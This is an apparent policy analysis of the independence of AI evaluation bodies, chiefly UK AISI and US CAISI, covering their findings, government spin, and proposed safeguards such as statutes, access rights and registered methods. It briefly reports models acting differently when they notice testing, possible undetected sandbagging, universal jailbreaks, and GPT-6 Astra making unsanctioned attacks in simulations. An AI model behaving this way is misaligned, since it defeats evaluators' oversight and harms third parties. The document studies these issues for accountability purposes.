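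- People without scientific training who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.
- Testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they attacked.

The third figure is easy to misread because it compares odds, not chances. If 20% of the people with only the internet had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of those with AI did. The executive summary's figure that models scored up to 60% above experts on open-ended science questions can also sound too large, because it is a relative difference. In biology, experts scored 38%, so the best models scored about 61%.

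The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described several findings differently from the report it accompanied.

| Subject | The institute's report | The government's press release |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | One model took about 40 times more effort to jailbreak than another released six months earlier, for biological misuse; progress elsewhere was much more limited | "Huge strides"; a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations |
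| Misbehaviour | No evidence yet that models spontaneously copy themselves or hide their abilities | No models "showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour" |
| Expert hacking tasks | Typically need more than ten years' experience | Need "up to 10 years" |
| Persuasion and emotional reliance | A section on each | Not mentioned |

All four differences make AI look safer or less capable. The second is the most serious, because the institute's actual claim was narrower. It had searched over 2,700 records of past tests for models reasoning about deliberately doing badly, and found none. But in a few cases models had noticed they were being tested and acted differently, and the institute warned that its monitors might be missing something.

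The 40-fold figure comes from comparing just two models. One took an expert ten minutes to jailbreak using a publicly known weakness, and the other took over seven hours. The institute also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks, so newness alone is no reason to expect the next generation to be safer.

The government played some things down, but it also wrote that AI was improving "at remarkable speed" and outperforming PhD-level researchers on knowledge tests. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, spoke of finding and fixing vulnerabilities "before they are widely used", so that Britain could "unlock its benefits for growth". A government that wants businesses to adopt AI would naturally present it as both powerful and increasingly safe. This framing reached at least one news audience through UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still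 ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025), which put the improvement first.

Developers had reason to dislike the finding of universal jailbreaks, though the report again protected them by not naming them. People who warn of catastrophe could cite models' growing ability to copy themselves, and sceptics the lack of spontaneous attempts to do so. The government mainly needed to soften the finding on safeguards, and did so in its press release.

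### Five descriptions of Mythos Preview

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's new model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also gave it a 32-step simulated attack that would take a person about 20 hours, similar to the one it later gave Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

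Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The institute limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems, as it later did for Kimi K3. It noted that the model was not penalized for setting off an alarm, and that it had failed to complete a second simulated attack, on an industrial site.

The institute called Claude Mythos Preview "a step up". Two days after the institute's post, Kendall and Jarvis wrote to business leaders that the model was "substantially more capable" at hacking than any the institute had assessed before. The communications regulator Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services that the model was "incrementally more capable", then described this as a clear escalation. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* used the word "unprecedented", which doesn't appear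 in the institute's post. UC Today pointed out that Mythos "does not dramatically outperform its peers on isolated tasks".

Most of these descriptions are defensible, because several models scored about the same as Mythos on easier single tasks, but Mythos got much further than any of them on the long attack. Ofcom's "incrementally" is the exception, since six extra steps out of 32 is a large gain.

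The ministers' figure for the speed of progress is harder to defend. They wrote that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, and attributed this figure to the institute. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives the institute's February estimate as 4.7 months. This is the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability under a tight limit on computing. Doubling every 4.7 months produces about a sixfold increase over a year, compared with eightfold for doubling every four months. The ministers may have seen a newer estimate that included Mythos, which had beaten the earlier trend. But the institute wrote in May that it was too early to tell whether a faster trend had begun.

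In December the government wanted companies to feel confident about using AI, and its wording moved toward reassurance. In April it wanted them to improve their computer security, and its wording moved toward alarm. Ministers therefore don't always influence how the public hears a finding in the same direction.

The Mythos result is little evidence of whether the institute is independent, because almost no one with power over the institute found it unwelcome. Anthropic had already announced that the model was dangerous, ministers used the result to support their security campaign, and people who fear catastrophe could cite it. The result might have discouraged some businesses from adopting AI, but the ministers publicized it anyway.

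A post from 28 September 2026 is better evidence. UK AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on other people's software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The institute published this in the same month that the White House asked OpenAI to withhold its models from British testers. That summer it had also published an *Incident Report* on tests that had reached real people, which embarrassed the institute itself as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.

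### Persuasion and attachment

The institute's largest published study of social effects came out five months after the renaming. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models, which tried to change participants' minds on 707 political issues. The researchers measured participants' agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversations, compared the results with a control group, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

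Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common fear, added less than half a point to the change in opinion on average. Telling a model to pack its arguments with facts and evidence raised that change from 8.3 points to 10.6. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Special training made a small open-weight model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so controlling only the biggest models wouldn't contain the risk. In one experiment, 36 to 42% of the change in opinion remained a month later.

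UK AISI gave a more worrying account of one of these results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It wrote that persuasiveness rises with a model's size, both for open models it had trained uniformly and for companies' finished products. Hackenburg and colleagues had found this for the open models but reported no reliable relationship for the companies' products, where a tenfold increase in computing went with a gain of only 0.32 points and the margin of error ran from −1.18 to 1.85. *Science* published the study that December, and the institute may have been relying on a revised analysis.

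The institute also reported reassuring findings about politics. In its survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users had asked about election topics in the week before the 2024 election. In its experiments, chatbots and ordinary internet searches improved people's political knowledge by almost exactly the same amount. The institute acknowledged that other researchers had found otherwise.

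This reassurance may not last. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found AI more persuasive. The subject remains on the institute's agenda. In May 2026, The Star listed the manipulation of human behaviour among the institute's main topics.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made a model warmer or colder toward its users by adjusting its internal activity. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 people to talk to one version only once.

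At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to four points, even though their attachment had grown. Users of the warm versions reported about six points more sadness when conversations ended, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to anyone's psychological or social health. A six-point difference is modest, and the participants had joined a study rather than sought out a companion. Still, the result is awkward for a government promoting AI use, though it has no bearing on most arguments about AI catastrophe.

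The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out the same month, includes this study's survey finding that 33% of participants had used AI for emotional support or company. Its section on emotional dependence leaves out the finding that the conversations brought no benefit. The institute's list of blog posts has no entry for the study either. The paper may have been finished too late for the report, and the researchers were free to publish it. Still, someone who read only the government's announcements would have learned that many people turn to AI for comfort, but not whether it helps them.

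### Criticism that the institute looks for the wrong dangers

Critics who think UK AISI exaggerates AI risks can draw much of their case from its own caveats. Its testers switch off companies' filters, attack networks that nobody is defending and give models large amounts of computing power. An ordinary criminal faces different conditions, so a successful attack in the laboratory may overstate the danger outside it.

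The institute replies that it measures what a model can do and probably underestimates it, because it often can't retrain the models it tests and doesn't always build the best tools for them. In one experiment, two weeks of work on the tools raised one model's hacking score by nearly ten percentage points. Both sides have a point, because the tests can understate a model's ability while overstating the harm it would do to a well-defended company. Readers can't tell which error is larger until the institute tests models against active defenders, which it has said it plans to do.

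Other critics think the institute neglects harms that AI is already causing, or relies on the wrong kind of test. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in May 2024 questioned the safety institute's effectiveness, the field's heavy dependence on testing models, and the voluntary arrangements with companies. Khlaaf later raised a similar concern about superficial tests when criticising the renaming.

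UK AISI says it chooses risks that governments have a role in addressing and that could cause "severe and widespread harm" and threaten national security. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's social research covers effects closely tied to models' abilities and excludes more diffuse economic and environmental effects.

That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it doesn't fully explain why bias is left out. Bias is as closely tied to the model as persuasion is. Testers can check whether a model treats similar job applicants differently by changing the applicant's name and repeating the question thousands of times. The institute's better defence is that many university researchers already study bias, while few can safely test whether a model helps with biological weapons.

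### Why before and after aren't enough

Even if the renaming had no effect on anyone at the institute, its reports would still have become more worrying because the models improved. In May 2024, models struggled with hacking challenges for university students. Less than two years later, Mythos Preview completed most of the expert challenges.

The tests changed too. In 2024 the institute counted a hacking challenge as solved if a model succeeded once in three tries, while later reports usually average the results of all attempts. Later tests also gave models much more computing power, which raises scores. Differences between 2024 and 2026 figures therefore reflect changes in both the models and the way they were tested.

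The institute's staff also changed. It had two dozen researchers in February 2024, according to UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), and has since grown to several times that size. Beaumont (2025) wrote *Our 2025 year in review* only a few months after arriving as director. The governing party changed in 2024 and the parent department in 2026, so even a sudden shift in tone could have several political causes besides the new name.

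METR, an American nonprofit evaluator with no British mandate, provides a limited outside comparison. By the institute's calculation from METR's data, the length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, slightly faster than the institute's own estimate of 4.7 months for hacking. The two organisations measure different skills, but British ministers can't have caused a trend that also appears in METR's results. The institute's hacking estimate also fell from eight months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026, while the institute's name and mandate stayed the same.

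The institute called safeguards "highly vulnerable" in 2024, and in its 2025 executive summary wrote that they were "improving, but vulnerabilities remain". It had an honest reason to change its wording, because the best-defended model now took hours of expert work to break instead of minutes. The change might look like a concession to the government or the companies because the institute had broken every system it attacked in both periods.

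The institute was already describing "an emphasis on national security-related risks" in the May 2024 statement that Computer Weekly quoted, so its security emphasis didn't begin with the new name. It has published more on loss of control and persuasion since the name changed, so ministers didn't end its public work on either. What it wrote about GPT-6 Astra also shows that it doesn't publish only what companies like.

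None of this shows what the institute chose not to publish. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI acknowledged in December 2025 that it had until then mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies. A political change could have affected those private reports, or which of them became public, without any sign of it on the blog.

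## Which rules could protect the institutes' findings

A law could require the institutes to publish the results they now keep private. But as long as companies supply their models voluntarily, some might respond by supplying fewer. Most rules that would protect findings either have a similar side effect or relieve only one of the pressures on the institutes.

| Rule | Pressure it would relieve | What it would leave or worsen |
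|---|---|---|
| Mandate in statute | Ministers or presidents rewriting the duties at will | Legislators' own politics; duties that are slow to update |
| Fixed-term director | Dismissal over an unwelcome finding | A loyal director would stay longer |
| Multi-year budget | The need to please whoever pays each year | Higher stakes in the year of the bid |
| Legal right of access | Developers' threats to withhold models | Political control; companies may supply only the legal minimum |
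| Duty to publish by a deadline | Suppression of finished results | Officials can cancel the test instead |
| Methods registered in advance | Choosing tests or thresholds to fit the results | The choice of topic and the wording |
| Second body that repeats tests | Errors and biases peculiar to one institute | Pressures that both bodies share |

### Statutes, fixed terms and budgets

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other accidents. Like the AI institutes, it can recommend changes but can't order them. Congress separated it from the Transportation Department in the 1970s so that it could criticize that department freely. Its five members serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. By law, the president may dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

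In May 2025 President Trump nevertheless dismissed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, and Brown sued. Such protections now look even weaker. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have constrained agencies' independence, and cites *Slaughter*, a case about Trump's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member. A fixed term without protection against dismissal gives officials even less security. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but Trump fired Erika McEntarfer from that job in August 2025, hours after the bureau reported weak job growth.

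A fixed term might still have helped CAISI a little. The Commerce Department described Collin Burns's removal as a change of plan about who would get the job, and it would have had more trouble saying that about someone already appointed for five years. But a fixed term could also let a president appoint a loyal director who would stay in charge after the next election.

An unusual rule also requires the NTSB to send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, and bars any official from demanding to approve it first. If CAISI had the same rule, Congress would learn how much money CAISI's staff thought they needed, and outsiders would have some of the evidence they lack to test Niskanen's budget theory.

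UK AISI already has a budget set for four years, so it does not have to bid for money every year. But more money depends on each bid. A warning that persuades ministers to add £5 million a year brings in £5 million under an annual budget and £20 million under a four-year settlement, so staff would have more reason to exaggerate in the year of the bid.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which forecasts the public finances, has several of these protections. It has its own statute and a legal right to government information, its chair serves a five-year term, and a parliamentary committee can veto the chair's appointment or dismissal. These protections did not stop Kwasi Kwarteng, then chancellor, from announcing large tax cuts in September 2022 without publishing an OBR forecast, although the office had offered one. Investors sold British government bonds, partly because they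 couldn't see how the government would fund its plans.

Parliament closed that gap in 2024 by requiring the OBR to assess any sufficiently large tax or spending plan and allowing it to begin on its own if the Treasury doesn't ask. CAISI had a similar problem in June 2026, when officials forced Anthropic's models offline largely without consulting it. Requiring officials to obtain and publish CAISI's assessment before restricting a model, or within days in an emergency, might have changed that, though better protection for CAISI's director would not have.

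### Access to models and the duty to publish

The European Union has gone further than Britain or the United States in asking for outside access. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). But the code is voluntary, and developers can often choose the evaluators.

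The NTSB has stronger powers and can demand records. It lets manufacturers help establish the facts of an accident but keeps them out of the analysis. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from its investigation of a panel that blew off an airliner, because the company had discussed the investigation with reporters. An AI institute could hardly discipline a developer this way, since it needs the developer's models more than the developer needs the institute's information.

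A British right of access would have had limited effect in September 2026, when the White House asked American companies to hold their models back from UK AISI. Parliament could have fined the companies or kept the models off the British market, but neither penalty would have given the testers access to a model. A legal requirement might also make companies cooperate less willingly. Developers now often supply versions without safeguards and explain how they work, but if compelled, they might provide only what the statute lists.

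A deadline for publication would relieve the pressure that has affected CAISI most visibly. Computer security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a similar period would suit most of the institutes' findings. The law would also have to specify who decides on redactions. If the developer or the commerce secretary decided, they could cite "trade secrets" or "national security" to remove almost anything embarrassing. An inspector or judge with a security clearance would be better.

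Officials who couldn't suppress a report could still stop the test that would produce it. A public register of the tests an institute has begun would expose some of these cases, but not the tests that staff never proposed because they knew the results would be unwelcome.

Private evaluators obtained fairly strong publication terms in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four evaluators work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact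 confidential information and ask for delays.

The public therefore knows more about what METR is allowed to publish than about what CAISI is. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but METR's position is less secure. A developer can decline to renew its agreement with METR, while a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. METR also faces political pressure even though it works outside government, as the chair of the Federal Trade Commission is investigating it.

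### Registered methods and repeated tests

Suppose two models are equally good, so each has an even chance of winning on any of eight benchmarks. A tester who wants to make one look bad, and who can choose three benchmarks after seeing the results, has about an 86% chance of finding three that it lost. If the tester has to name the three beforehand, the chance that the model loses all of them is only 12.5%.

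An institute can register a test without revealing the tasks to developers. It can write down its tasks, scoring rules and threshold for concern, and publish only a cryptographic hash of the document, a short code that would change if anybody altered the text. When the report comes out, a cleared reviewer can check the document against the hash. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a dated hash, published beforehand, would have let it prove this.

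NIST has adopted a related safeguard in another programme, launched in July, in which volunteers submit models for testing on hidden data in a closed environment (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, 2026). The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Hidden data prevent developers from training on the answers, but testers could still change a threshold.

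Registered methods also protect findings only if superiors can't overrule them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using "noise infusion", which adds small random changes to statistics so that nobody can work out an individual's answers. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) called the order apparently unprecedented, because it overrode the agencies' experts and took effect without public comment. There is a real argument for publishing exact figures. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) called the order "a positive shift" in balancing confidentiality, accuracy and availability, but the bureau could hardly have criticized its own department in public.

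The Census Bureau had more legal protection than CAISI has. A federal rule known as the Trust Regulation requires statistical agencies to control their own methods and to be free from "undue influence". NIST isn't a statistical agency, so the rule doesn't cover CAISI.

Repeating a test works best when the second body depends on different people from the first. If two institutes each miss 40% of serious flaws, and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only 16%. But if the developer's terms of access hide 30% of the flaws from both institutes, and each independently misses a seventh of the rest, each still misses 40% and together they miss about 31%. A second institute that tests the same restricted version for the same few days therefore adds little.

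Japan's testers could evaluate GLM-5.3 without asking Z.ai or Washington, but for closed models a second body would need its own right of access.

### Two warnings from 2026

On 19 August the Commerce Department replaced its scientific integrity policy. The January 2025 version required that findings "are not suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes", according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. The new version omits this requirement. *The sentence that used to protect*, an openly hostile newsletter article from Platypus Economics, counted ten uses of "inappropriate influence" in the old text and none in the new. It also found that the department had dropped a career integrity official and an annual public report.

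The change applies to NIST because the Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026) covers all of the department's operating units, and NIST is one of them. But units may keep their own policies if these don't conflict with the new order. NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024) prohibits political interference in research and forbids "censorship, unreasonable delay, and suppression" when officials clear results for release. NIST's rule may survive, because banning something the new order doesn't mention doesn't necessarily conflict with it. The department's integrity officer will decide whether it does, and that officer reports to the deputy secretary, a political appointee.

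The new order keeps some protection. It prohibits falsification, which includes omitting results in a way that makes the research record inaccurate, and it applies to political appointees. But an official who withholds an accurate report hasn't falsified it. The order also doesn't cover White House staff, who are outside the department.

CAISI has lost less protection than it might seem. The departmental ban was still formally in place in June, when the administration told the centre to pause its reports, even though Trump had ordered agencies in May 2025 to return to their integrity policies of January 2021 (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Environmental Justice Tracker*, 2025). If Wired's sources are right about the unpublished red-teaming study, NIST officials held it back for political reasons while NIST's own ban was in force. Scientists can cite a ban in a complaint, but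 it does little when staff suppress their own work or when officials describe a political delay as an administrative one.

*'Gold Standard Science' Plans Emphasize Existing Agency Efforts* (Daniel, 2025) found that agencies responding to Trump's order mostly promised to continue what they were already doing. That was reassuring at the time, but Commerce cut its ban 11 months later.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is an example of how reporting lines can expose research to political pressure. In July 2025 it closed its research office and replaced it with one inside the office of the agency's head. Nextgov's *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (2026) reports that Maureen Gwinn, the senior science official there, told Congress she had written a memo to make sure research was "in agreement with administration priorities". A Democratic congressman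 said the memo set out a "no surprises" policy and required political leaders' support for all the office's scientific activities. Gwinn acknowledged some delays related to executive orders but gave no examples.

An advocacy group counted 61 peer-reviewed studies by EPA scientists from January to early May 2026, compared with 339 in all of 2024. At that rate the 2026 total would be about 180, nearly half below the 2024 total. Departures and reassignments could explain much of the fall without any censorship.

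In response to similar criticism, EPA's *FACT CHECK* (2026) said that a political appointee had also led the old office under Biden. That is a fair point about appointments but doesn't answer the complaint about the memo. Republicans on the committee argued that scientists who work near the people writing regulations can advise them earlier. CAISI's supporters hope for the same benefit from moving its staff closer to the White House. The EPA case is a reason to ask, before any such move, whether scientists would need political approval to begin a study or release its results.

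### The bills before Congress

Congress has two main proposals for CAISI, and neither would make it independent.

| Question | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Where would the centre sit? | In NIST | In the Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Who chooses the director? | The commerce secretary | The commerce secretary |
| Must developers allow outside testing? | No | Large developers must hire a licensed auditor and give it access |
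| What must they or the centre publish? | The centre may publish its evaluations | Developers must report on new models, with redactions |

The 16 June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would let the director publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". This would at least make clear who decides, but the draft sets no term for the director and no limits on dismissal by the secretary, so the director may not decide freely.

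The bill could also give companies more control over reports. CAISI would need a developer's consent to publish any information the developer had provided. A score that CAISI calculated itself arguably falls outside this rule, but a company's lawyers might argue that the rule applies when the test required private access. Legislators could settle this by stating that CAISI's own results are not information provided by the developer.

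Another provision would address the events of June by requiring the White House to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy and allowing the director to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. CAISI would also have to evaluate frontier models from both the United States and its adversaries. This would make it harder to stop testing American models, but not harder to stop publishing the results.

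The House Science Committee added several duties to the bill before approving it. One duty is to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research autonomously, which would bring the centre closer to studying loss of control. The section would expire after five years, so staff would again depend on legislators' support as the date approached.

Committee approval does not guarantee that a bill will become law. Axios (2024) reported that the same committee approved nine AI bills in September 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* records that one would have created a similar centre to evaluate the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. That bill lapsed. The stated purpose of the 2026 bill does not mention robustness, resilience or safety.

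The Great American AI Act would make CAISI an overseer of private auditors. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the centre could revoke an auditor's licence for "material failures of independence". Auditors would report to CAISI, and state attorneys general could request the same reports. Sharing the reports would itself be a useful protection, because one administration couldn't easily suppress a document that officials in several states already had.

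The draft would let CAISI charge fees to auditors and large developers. Fees would make CAISI less dependent on Congress but more dependent on the industry, especially if a few companies paid most of them. The draft has stalled, but on 23 July members of both parties introduced a stand-alone bill containing the draft's proposals for audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

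Some legislators have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department, according to Transformer, partly because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth may conflict with safety. Energy has experience with secret weapons research and large computers. But it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so the centre would still be in a department with commercial interests. No move is imminent. The AI Security and Innovation Act would allow but not require the secretary to study whether to take CAISI out of NIST, and the study wouldn't cover other departments.

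### An evaluation clearinghouse

If developers choose their own auditors, they can choose lenient ones. Suppose five auditors rate a model's risk on a 100-point scale. The correct rating is 50, but some auditors are consistently stricter than others, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points. An auditor assigned at random will give a rating of 50 on average, while the most lenient of the five will give about 38. If developers choose the most lenient auditor, the published ratings will understate the risk even if every auditor is honest.

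In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a clearinghouse meant to prevent this. A federal body would accredit auditors, assign them to audits neutrally and fund the system through industry fees. The clearinghouse remains a proposal.

The clearinghouse would guard against capture by companies better than against political control. Companies couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work, but a president who controlled the clearinghouse might influence which auditors it accredited. The federation expects partisan influence on agencies to grow but still thinks agencies can usefully oversee private auditors. The fees are also a weak point because they would be voluntary, and a large developer could threaten to opt out.

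### The case against independence

To judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear or biological weapon, testers may need to know which details governments keep classified. Intelligence agencies share such knowledge most readily with people they know and can supervise. An institute that is more independent of government might receive less of it, and could then dismiss a dangerous answer or raise the alarm over a harmless one.

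A contractor-run laboratory might avoid part of this problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one under the Commerce Department, similar to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs for NASA. The federation cites experts who think such laboratories succeed when the sponsor sets the research objectives and lets the laboratory decide how to meet them. It also acknowledges that the Energy Department's closer oversight of its laboratories led to complaints of micromanagement. Because the sponsor would still fund the laboratory, this arrangement would protect its methods better than its budget.

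Independence can also reduce an institute's influence. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and the head of a fully independent watchdog would be unlikely to do both jobs. Ministers may ignore a body that they don't control, as Kwarteng did with the OBR. But investors noticed the missing forecast, and he lost his job within weeks. An independent institute can therefore have influence if people outside government trust it and notice when ministers ignore it. Earning that trust takes years of accurate public reports, and CAISI has published few.

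The hardest argument to answer is that these protections weaken democratic control. Voters can remove a government that spends too much on remote dangers or too little on urgent ones, but not a director with a fixed term and a protected budget. Such a director could also tend to overstate risks out of sincere belief, and nobody would be in a position to object.

Under NIST's 2024 order, political appointees may set research priorities but shouldn't suppress findings, which is a reasonable division of authority. By that standard, British ministers were entitled to take bias off UK AISI's list of topics, but they couldn't have withheld a finding about bias that its staff had already made. The division is less clear when officials cancel a study because early results look bad. Requiring staff to publish whatever they have found when officials stop a study would cover most such cases and still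 let elected politicians decide what to study next.
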